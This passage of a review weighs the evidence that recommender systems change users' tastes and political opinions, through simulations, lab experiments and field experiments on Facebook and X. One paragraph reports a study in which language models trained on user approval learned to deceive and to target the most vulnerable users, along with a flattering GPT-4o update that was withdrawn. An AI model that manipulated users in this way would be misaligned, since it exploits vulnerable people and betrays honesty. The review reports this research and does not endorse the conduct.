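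To calculate the score, designers must say how tastes would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted recommender, assuming some rule for how tastes normally evolve, or holding tastes fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans object to a fixed model of preferences, because a user who becomes interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations suited to her old tastes. Designers could avoid this by updating the baseline before each decision, but then every small change the system caused would become part of the next baseline.

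Farquhar and colleagues tried all three versions in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time, but none stopped the drift. The simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

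The method is therefore safe only if influence that the system has no incentive to exert is mostly harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. But stability fails in their example of someone who is radicalised by the content that most interests her, since a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still recommend it. The method is also hard to apply, because experiments generally can't identify the effects it needs beyond a single step. On a real platform, the designers would have to rely on simulated people or further assumptions.

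### What platforms train for

The best-known evidence of intent to change users comes from a conference talk in early 2019. Minmin Chen of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, described a YouTube algorithm called Reinforce. According to a June 2019 report in the New Statesman, she said her team could "really lead the users towards a different state" instead of offering them more of what they already knew. The talk was highly technical, and its video had fewer than a thousand views when the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose found it, according to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019).

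"State" is also the standard term in reinforcement learning for the situation in which software acts, and on a video service that may be little more than a record of recent viewing. Chen's remark is therefore not necessarily an admission that YouTube alters minds, although it sounds like one. It shows that her team wanted to move people beyond familiar videos, but not that anyone's tastes changed. The measured gains were also small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that YouTube's live tests, which covered components of the recommender rather than a complete replacement, changed watch time by less than one per cent.

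The Chinese company Kuaishou has built a recommender that aims at longer-term results. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how it tries to increase the value of each viewer's continuing relationship with a particular creator. In a test on Kwai's live-streaming feed between July and October 2024, the system served a random fifth of users, more than 20 million people, and revenue rose by 38.64 per cent relative to the rest. In a later test on Kuaishou's short-video feed, it raised average watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent.

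Revenue and new fans, which were among the reported measures, can't show whether live-stream viewers grew fonder of certain hosts or the system got better at matching hosts with viewers who were ready to pay.

In other papers, "long-term" often means a short time. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform, in which reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent compared with a myopic policy. The system planned only to the end of a session and counted ten seconds as a "long watch". *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also maximises reward per session, and bases its main claim on estimates from past logs. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) includes retention in its measures of satisfaction, but its live tests lasted seven days. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement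 Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), the evidence of long-term satisfaction is that interactions lasted longer and earned more total reward.

A session may contain dozens of videos, far more than the three steps in the worked example, so a system that plans to the end of a session could gain by changing what someone is in the mood for. It has much less to gain by developing a taste over months, because the resulting clicks fall outside the total it maximises. Even with a longer horizon, training would have to detect the effect of one recommendation on clicks weeks later, despite everything else that happened to the user in between. Both points count against Russell's claim as a description of current systems, but neither rules it out.

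None of these platform studies measured users' preferences before and after exposure. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and nobody appears to have published a measurement for a deployed long-horizon system since. Their own study used simulations, in a setting they deliberately chose so that manipulation would benefit the system, but it is sometimes cited as if it had measured a deployed one. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced in a news item that the study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

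A similar experiment with chatbots suggests that small average gains can hide large effects on a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average. These users were also simulated, but companies do train chatbots on approval from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

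A platform could test Russell's claim more directly than anyone seems to have done. It could randomly assign some users to a myopic recommender and others to a long-horizon one for several months, then show both groups the same varied selection of items. If the groups chose different items, and still did weeks later, the long-horizon system would have had a lasting effect. A survey outside the app could help show whether that effect was a change in taste or only a habit. The platform would also need to look beyond averages, since the strongest effects might be confined to a small group.

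## Laboratory experiments on ratings, opinions and learning

A platform's log records how people responded to the recommendations they got, but not how they would have responded to different ones. Researchers can estimate this in a laboratory by randomly assigning people to different recommendations and asking everyone the same questions. Interpreting the answers is harder, because someone can give a film a higher rating without liking it more.

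### Ratings that follow predictions

Film sites often show a predicted rating on the same screen that asks for the user's own. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested whether the prediction affects the rating. They asked film fans to re-rate films and altered some of the predictions shown. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. Those who saw one tended to shift their ratings towards it, whether or not it was accurate. Changing the rating scale made little difference.

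Cosley and his team also found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions. Joseph Konstan, a team member who had worked on GroupLens, found this somewhat reassuring. He said in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a system that lies gains influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. This loss of trust protects people only from manipulation they notice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments with a different kind of software, in which participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had changed their judgements by the same amount.

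*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first two, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, so they did not need the prediction as a reminder, as they might when rating a film seen two years ago. The third used jokes. The researchers showed people arbitrary or deliberately wrong predictions, and the ratings again moved towards them.

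They explained this as *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number already in view and adjust too little. But the effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so people seem to have treated the number partly as evidence about the programme.

In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same researchers then measured how much people would pay for songs. They attached randomly chosen recommendations to the songs in one experiment and added errors to a real system's recommendations in another. In both, people were willing to pay more for songs shown with higher ratings. Offering more money is a bigger commitment than giving an extra star, so this is some evidence that people were not merely being agreeable.

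These results don't establish whether the predictions changed how much people liked the items or only how they rated them. Suppose a woman sees a predicted rating of 4.5 beside a comedy and gives it a 4, when she would otherwise have given it 3.5. She may have enjoyed it more because she expected to. Or she may have enjoyed it just as much as she would have anyway, been unsure whether to give it a 3.5 or a 4, and used the prediction to choose. The prediction affected her liking only in the first case, and even then the effect might not have lasted beyond that evening.

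The ratings experiments therefore support only a weak version of the shaping claim. They show that people partly construct their stated preferences when asked, using whatever information is in front of them. That is a problem for anyone who treats a rating as a measure of settled taste, as most early designers did.

### When the rating becomes training data

A small bias in one person's rating matters more if a company uses the rating to train its recommender system. The system then treats a rating it influenced as an independent report of the user's taste, which Adomavicius and his colleagues call *preference pollution*.

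In an invented example, a system predicts that a user will give a film 4 stars. Without seeing the prediction she would have given it 3, but she sees the 4 and gives it 3.4. The company records an error of 0.6 stars when the true error was 1, so the system looks more accurate than it is. The system then trains on the 3.4, which raises its predictions for people with similar ratings, and those predictions influence their ratings. This is a form of performative prediction that can occur even if the system never changes which films anyone watches.

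In the GroupLens trial of 1997, readers could see the predictions before they gave their own ratings, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement between the two.

Cosley and colleagues pointed out that pollution could also help people manipulate a recommender system. A publisher might use a few fake accounts to inflate the predicted ratings for its own book, which might lead genuine readers to rate it more highly. Those readers' ratings would be much harder to detect than the fake ones, because real people would have given them in good faith.

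Hiding a film's predicted rating until a user has rated it would help reduce the bias if she came across the film by accident, but not if she chose it because of its predicted 4.5 stars. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) examined whether different ways of displaying ratings could reduce the bias.

### Search rankings and unfamiliar candidates

The order of a list may influence opinions much as a displayed score does. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the American experiments, people read short descriptions of two candidates for prime minister of Australia and said which they preferred. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine and answered the same questions again.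 Everyone had access to the same web pages, but in different orders. One group saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the other, and a control group saw a mixture.

Epstein and Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift voting preferences by 20 per cent or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. These percentages measure the growth in the number of people who supported the favoured candidate. If support rose from 100 to 139 people in a group of 200, the shift would be 39 per cent, but the candidate's share of the vote would have risen by only 19.5 percentage points.

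In 2017 the pair and two colleagues reported a replication, which was therefore not independent. They found a shift of 39 per cent, close to the 37 per cent in one of the original experiments. A warning about the biased ranking reduced the shift to 22 per cent, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14 per cent. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the shift.

These experiments are good evidence that the order of search results alone can change what people say about a candidate. But few Americans know much about Australian politicians, so the results were nearly all the information participants had. They also gave their second answer right after searching. In a real campaign, a voter would hear from friends, newspapers and the candidates before voting.

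### Video recommendations on familiar issues

Americans have heard far more about gun control than about Australian elections, so their views on gun control should be harder to change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments but excluded about a fifth of the participants in the first three, mostly for taking part more than once or for not engaging with the site.

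In the first three experiments, each person watched an opening video and then chose the next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube and adjusted the mix. The *balanced* version offered two videos on the same side as the last one and two on the opposing side, while the *slanted* version offered three and one. People answered questions about the issue a week beforehand and again right after watching, and the researchers averaged their answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

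The slanted version raised liberal videos as a share of what liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12 points. It also had large but inconsistent effects on how long moderates stayed, compared with an average visit of 23 minutes. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations. In another, those who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner.

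Opinions moved much less. Most of the differences in policy views were too small to distinguish from chance, even though the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, which concerned the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. One step on a question with five possible answers is worth 0.25, so a shift of 0.05 is equivalent to a fifth of the group moving one step on every question.

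Liu and colleagues conclude that their results are hard to reconcile with the popular claim that YouTube radicalises its users en masse. They are right about the short term, but their two versions differed only modestly. Over four choices, a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is between a quarter and a half of one video per person, so a large change in anyone's view of the minimum wage would have been surprising.

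In the fourth experiment, a stronger test, 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage instead of choosing their own. Some sequences stayed equally extreme, while others became more extreme to imitate a "rabbit hole", in which an app leads a viewer towards ever more extreme material. The researchers had to construct the sequences themselves, because in their YouTube data extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate recommendations. Making the videos increasingly extreme had no detectable effect on opinions, but moderates who watched conservative videos ended up with somewhat different views from moderates who watched liberal ones.

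The videos persuaded some people, so a recommender that determined which side moderates heard from could affect their opinions, at least briefly. The researchers found little effect from making the mix more one-sided or the material more extreme. They gave liberals and conservatives only like-minded opening videos, so the experiments do not directly test the assumption in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation that showing partisans material from the other side makes them more partisan.

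Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out effects from months of exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group. The recommendations also didn't draw on each viewer's history, so the experiments tested slant rather than personalisation. An earlier version of YouTube's algorithm may have behaved differently. However, Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments produced strong effects. This weakens the usual objection that 23 minutes is too short to change anyone's mind.

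### Learning from a feed

The participants in these experiments already had views about gun control or some idea of what they liked on television. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (2025), Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner studied the classification of imaginary aliens, a subject on which nobody had prior views. They recruited just under 350 people online, and their main analysis covers 200.

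Each alien belonged to one of eight categories and had six features, such as brightness and curvature. Grey boxes hid the features until people clicked on them. A control group saw all the categories equally often and had to open every box. An active-learning group chose which categories to study. For three other groups, an algorithm chose the aliens, with some differences in how people uncovered the features.

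The algorithm was a simplified version of one that YouTube engineers had described in 2016. It estimated how likely a person was to open each kind of box:

estimate = (times opened + 1) / (aliens seen + 2)

A participant who had opened the brightness box on eight of ten aliens and the curvature box on one would get estimates of 9/12 (0.75) for brightness and 2/12 (about 0.17) for curvature. The algorithm used all six estimates to predict how many boxes she would open on each of 32 aliens. It kept the 12 aliens with the highest predictions and picked one at random, favouring those with higher predictions. It repeated this for 128 aliens, updating the estimates each time. Its objective was to maximise clicks on boxes, while the participant's goal was to learn the categories.

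People in the personalised groups saw a narrower range of aliens and opened fewer boxes. In the two sets of categories covered by the main analysis, 109 of the 120 people in these groups never saw at least one of the eight categories. The personalised groups later made more mistakes than the control group when classifying new aliens.

People can't be expected to recognise a category they have never seen, but participants in the personalised groups were often very sure of their wrong answers about unfamiliar aliens when they rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They could have chosen a label they had not come across before, but they usually put the alien in a category they already knew, according to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns*. In SciTechDaily's *How your online feed gives you the illusion of knowing more*, Bahg said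 that they were "even more confident when they were actually incorrect".

The active-learning group is the most useful comparison because its members were also free to ignore features and categories, yet they studied all eight categories fairly evenly and represented them about as accurately as the control group. This suggests that the harm came from the algorithm and not simply from the freedom to skip information.

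The evidence is weaker than the headlines about it suggest. Bahg and colleagues had only 20 people in each combination of group and category set. They reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. On a detailed measure of which categories people confused with which, Bayes factors of about 4 to 30 favoured the hypothesis that personalisation distorted learning. On plain accuracy, the factors were only 1.4 to 10, and for one of the two category sets none exceeded 2.2, which is very weak evidence. The researchers found no support for distortion in another test, where people judged whether two aliens came from the same category. A third set of categories was so hard that even the control group did badly. The pattern in people's confidence came partly from an exploratory analysis, so it especially needs replication.

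Even so, this experiment, unlike the others, can show how an algorithm hinders people's goals without changing them. The participants were trying to learn, and the algorithm kept them busy in a way that made them worse at it. A person who uses a video app to learn about cooking could have the same trouble if the app showed her only the kinds of lesson she tended to finish. She might still want to cook and believe she was learning to, but never find out about other parts of cooking, such as sauces. *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that an algorithm that maximised diversity instead of engagement might produce better results.

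Telling people about the filtering may reduce their confidence. Zhong and Deng, in *When Personalization Backfires*, showed 200 people identical reviews, described either as a summary of everyone's opinions or as a selection based on the reader's preferences. People who thought the reviews had been selected for them were less confident in their decisions, apparently because they wondered what was missing. Participants in the alien experiment had no such warning and seem to have assumed that the aliens they saw were typical of the rest.

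## Field experiments on social media feeds

Participants in a laboratory study typically watch a few videos on a site they will never use again. To learn what weeks or months of recommendations do, researchers have to alter the feeds people use every day, while those people keep talking to friends and following the news. Many of these field experiments compare an algorithmic feed, from a recommender system, with a chronological (newest-first) feed. They have mostly measured political attitudes, whereas experiments on films, music and shopping focus more on tastes.

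### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a large experiment that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram in late 2020. They moved some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months around the US presidential election and left others on the default algorithm.

People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook they also saw fewer uvcivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers detected no change in people's political knowledge or attitudes, including issue polarisation (how far apart people are on policy) and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party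 than towards the other). The effects of some changes in content may have cancelled out, since people saw more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones.

Other experiments in the same collaboration also found no effect on political attitudes. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, these experiments reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded people.

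Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later challenged the study's comparison with the chronological feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to limit misinformation about voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed during the experiment, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

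The original study found that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have reduced the untrustworthy share by only about 22 per cent (1 − 0.591/0.76 = 0.22). This is a rough upper limit on the correction, because the changes did not cover the whole period and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge in election misinformation may also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

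In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) describes a leaked congressional memo that he helped write and that covers 12 of the 63 changes. One change reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement, so 70 per cent confidence led to a 70 per cent reduction. Facebook withdrew several of these measures around the start of December, while the experiment was still running, and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The control group's feed therefore probably changed more than once.

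Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta maintained that it had been forthcoming. According to University College Dublin, Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors but says it had no right to approve the results before publication. Jackson writes that the study's authors stand by their results, which they say they had described as more nuanced than Meta suggested.

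The dispute is mainly about what people saw, not what they came to believe. Moving to a chronological feed still greatly changed people's experience but did not detectably change their attitudes. However, the chronological feed was compared with an algorithm tuned more cautiously than usual, so the result might have been different in an ordinary year.

The experiment would have had another problem even if Meta had changed nothing. The participants had already been using the algorithmic feed before it began, and Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind could not determine whether that feed had already shaped their views. If Facebook's recommendations had led a man to follow twenty partisan pages over the years, a chronological feed would still show him posts from all twenty. To measure this earlier influence, researchers would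 need to start with people who were not using the algorithmic feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that included posts from accounts they did not follow, and "Following", a chronological feed. This choice allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) without the company's help.

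The researchers recruited active American users of the platform through the polling firm YouGov in July 2023, more than six months after Elon Musk bought it. Of these users, 76 per cent said they normally used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, with equal probability, and paid people $2.50 to stay on it and complete a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second.

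This gave the researchers two experiments in one, with the following results.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
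| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

(The last two rows cover fewer people, especially the last, because only about half of the participants let the researchers collect the names of accounts they followed.)

Switching the algorithm on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as immigration, inflation and crime, by 4.7 points. It increased the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points, and the share without a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points. People who switched it on were 5.2 points less likely to reduce their use of X. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. Neither change detectably affected party identification or affective polarisation.

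The differences are *intention-to-treat effects*, which compare people by the feed the researchers assigned them, even if they used a different one. This keeps the groups comparable. Someone assigned to the algorithmic feed may hate it and go back to the chronological one after two days. If the researchers left out such people, the remaining group would contain a larger share of people who like the algorithm than the group assigned to stay on the chronological feed.

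Intention-to-treat effects usually understate the effect on people who follow instructions. Suppose one in ten of those told to switch feeds never did, while everyone told not to switch complied. An average effect of 5.5 points would then come from the nine-tenths who switched, so the effect on them would be 5.5/0.9, or about 6.1 points. In the experiment, 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Estimates for those people were close to the main results.

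In outline, Gauthier and colleagues estimated both effects with one equation:

outcome = α + β₁(began chronological, assigned algorithmic) + β₂(began algorithmic, assigned chronological) + β₃(began algorithmic) + controls

Each bracket equals 1 for people who fit its description and 0 for everyone else. For the Trump question, without controls, α is 19.6, the percentage among people who stayed on the chronological feed. β₁, the effect of switching the algorithm on, is 5.5, and β₂, the effect of switching it off, is −1.0. β₃ is 3.8, the difference between people who stayed on the algorithmic feed and those who stayed on the chronological one. Random assignment makes β₁ and β₂ causal estimates, but β₃ may reflect only differences between the people who chose each feed.

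### How strong the evidence is

The estimated effect of switching on the algorithmic feed comes from 1,206 people, fewer than a quarter of the sample. The increase of 5.5 points on the Trump question equals about 32 people in the group of 580. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feed had no effect, was 0.022 for that question, 0.023 for policy priorities and 0.009 for Zelensky. A researcher who asks enough questions will get some p-values near 0.02 by chance.

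Gauthier and colleagues dealt with this by combining all the questions on policy and current events into a single index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a p-value of 0.004. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The overall result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of asking many questions, although the effect on any single question is less certain. In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa calls the changes "small but meaningful", which seems a fair description of changes over seven weeks.

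The asymmetry has to be tested directly, because two effects can fail to differ significantly even when only one of them is significant. If the effects were symmetrical, switching off would have moved the index by about −0.12, but the estimate was +0.017. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.004 for that difference. For the Trump question alone, the same calculation gives about 0.1, so the asymmetry there could easily be due to chance.

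Even if the asymmetry is real, it may come mostly from differences between the two groups of users rather than from the direction of the switch. The "on" experiment included only people who had chosen the chronological feed, and the "off" experiment included only people who had been using the default. Chronological users were slightly older, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for hard news. They may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure. For example, people who want control over what they read might have chosen the chronological feed for that reason and reacted more strongly when they lost it.

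The researchers checked for this in two ways. They reweighted the results so that each group had the other's mix of ages, education levels and so on, and the asymmetry remained. They also used everyone's background to predict who would have started on the chronological feed. People predicted to have started on that feed responded no differently from the rest, although those who had actually used it did. These checks make it unlikely that the measured differences explain the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out unmeasured traits. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, made the same point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

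People told to switch feeds were also slightly more likely to drop out (22.7 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent of the others). The researchers calculated how much the results could change if those who dropped out differed from those who stayed, and concluded that dropouts did not explain the effects.

These points limit who else the result of switching on applies to, but they don't undermine it for the people it covers, because the researchers assigned feeds at random within that group. Nobody knows whether the 76 per cent who began on the algorithmic feed would have responded the same way when they first used it. Some of the "on" group had probably used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, since Twitter introduced it in 2016.

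### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. A language model classified the posts, and the researchers checked the classifications against human judgements. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. The share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0 and 33.0 per cent, so the algorithmic feed still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (27.3 against 21.5 per cent), while news outlets' share was lower (11.3 against 26.7 per cent).

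People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts. To isolate the effect of these new follows, the researchers compared what people would have seen on their chronological feeds after the seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. The algorithm had in effect changed the chronological feed too, which people usually treat as the neutral alternative.

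This mechanism could explain why switching off the algorithmic feed had no effect on X or Facebook, since people would keep seeing posts from the accounts they had started following. It also fits experiments in which people left a platform entirely and so stopped seeing those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

The table seems to support this account. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithmic feed gave answers much like those of people who had used it all along. But this may be a coincidence, because the two groups were different kinds of people to begin with.

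The evidence that new follows caused the change in opinions is weaker than the evidence for the change itself. The 3.7-point rise in the share of people following any conservative account amounts to about ten people out of 270. The researchers also randomised feeds, not follows, so they can't rule out that people changed their minds first and then followed accounts that agreed with them.

The experiment also did not switch anyone's algorithm on and then off again. Nature Asia's press release claims that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, but that is an inference from people who had used the algorithm before the study. A third phase that returned the 580 users to their old feed for some months would have tested the claim directly, as would an experiment that removed the newly followed accounts from some people's feeds but not others'.

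Outside experts generally praised the study but disagreed a little about what it showed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the effects seemed to come from the amplification of engaging content "rather than through direct ideological persuasion". He thought conservative content happened to be engaging at that place and time. The posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which fits his explanation. But a ranking designed only for engagement can still expose people to persuasive posts, so his explanation is more about what the system was built to do than how its users changed their minds. The experiment can't show whether the ranking favoured conservative posts only because they were engaging.

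The effect also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the results depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. X has since changed its algorithm, so its political effect in 2026 may differ.

The effect of a chronological feed on engagement may vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates this effect without assigning people to such a feed. It finds that the feed would have reduced engagement on average but increased it in about a third of the months.

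### Re-ranking hostile posts

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, so even a clear effect doesn't show which change caused it. Two later experiments kept the platform's feed and altered particular kinds of post within it.

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their algorithmic feeds as they scrolled. According to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile,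 and these made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed before the researchers changed anything.

After three days of normal use, one group had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week, and another had extra ones inserted. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both p-values were about 0.035. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with three or more years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling.

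That comparison makes the effect sound more durable than the evidence allows, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the final survey. The two main effects were similar in size, which is slightly odd because the first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its controls and the second saw only 23 per cent more. Both estimates are imprecise, so the true effects may be less alike. However, about three-quarters of the participants noticed no change to their experience of X, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

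This finding is consistent with the X study, which found no effect on affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post as sharply as they could, whereas Gauthier and colleagues compared two complete feeds that X offered. A ranking can affect how people feel about the other party even if the difference between X's two feeds in 2023 did not.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and much longer test. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another also demoted insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts with ones that challenged partisan stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both sides. The last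 added news from 95 credible sources.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a company would not necessarily lose engagement by adopting such a ranking. They also reported slightly worse experiences of the platforms.

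The effect on polarisation was only just significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones, which probably diluted the effect. The study lasted six months, and the researchers cite evidence that people adjust to platform changes over about three months, so they think their results reflect a settled response and not a brief reaction to something new. The altered ranking therefore produced a real but very small change, at least in feelings about political parties.

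### Opinions, priorities and goals

The results on policy priorities are more relevant to people's goals than the ratings in laboratory experiments, which only measure how much someone liked an item such as a film. A person who ranks immigration above health care is indicating what she wants the government to achieve, and a lasting change in that ranking could alter how she votes or which causes she supports.

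But answering a survey takes little effort, and ranking immigration first doesn't show that a respondent is trying to bring anything about. She may also rank it first because her feed has been full of it that week. The other outcomes are less closely related to goals. For example, a woman who cares about the rule of law may change her opinion of the Trump investigations without changing that goal. If she reads a series of posts claiming that the prosecutors are acting for political reasons, she may decide that the investigations are unacceptable because she still cares about the rule of law.

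Roland Hodler and his co-authors suggest in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than seven weeks to change. Goals might change at either pace. Researchers could find out more by recording whether people later donated, volunteered or voted differently. Following a new account is at least an action, not just an answer to a question, but it takes one tap and is mainly a choice about what to read.

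We may learn more from the experiment about a goal that many participants already had. Of those who began on the chronological feed, 73 per cent used X for hard news, and the algorithmic feed more than halved the share of posts from news outlets. Someone who opened the app for the day's news would have seen less reporting and more commentary from activists, even if her goal stayed the same. It is uncertain whether she would have ended up less informed. In the 2020 experiment, political knowledge did not detectably change when people switched feeds, perhaps because they could get news elsewhere.

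## Evidence from streaming, shopping and video platforms

A streaming service can find out within days whether a new recommender gets people to watch more, but finding out whether it changed what they like is much harder. Suppose a woman watches a dating show because it filled the top of her screen. This may be a *diverted choice*, meaning her taste hasn't changed and she would have watched a thriller if one had been there instead. Or she may have an *altered taste*, meaning she would now pick dating shows even from a screen that didn't favour them.

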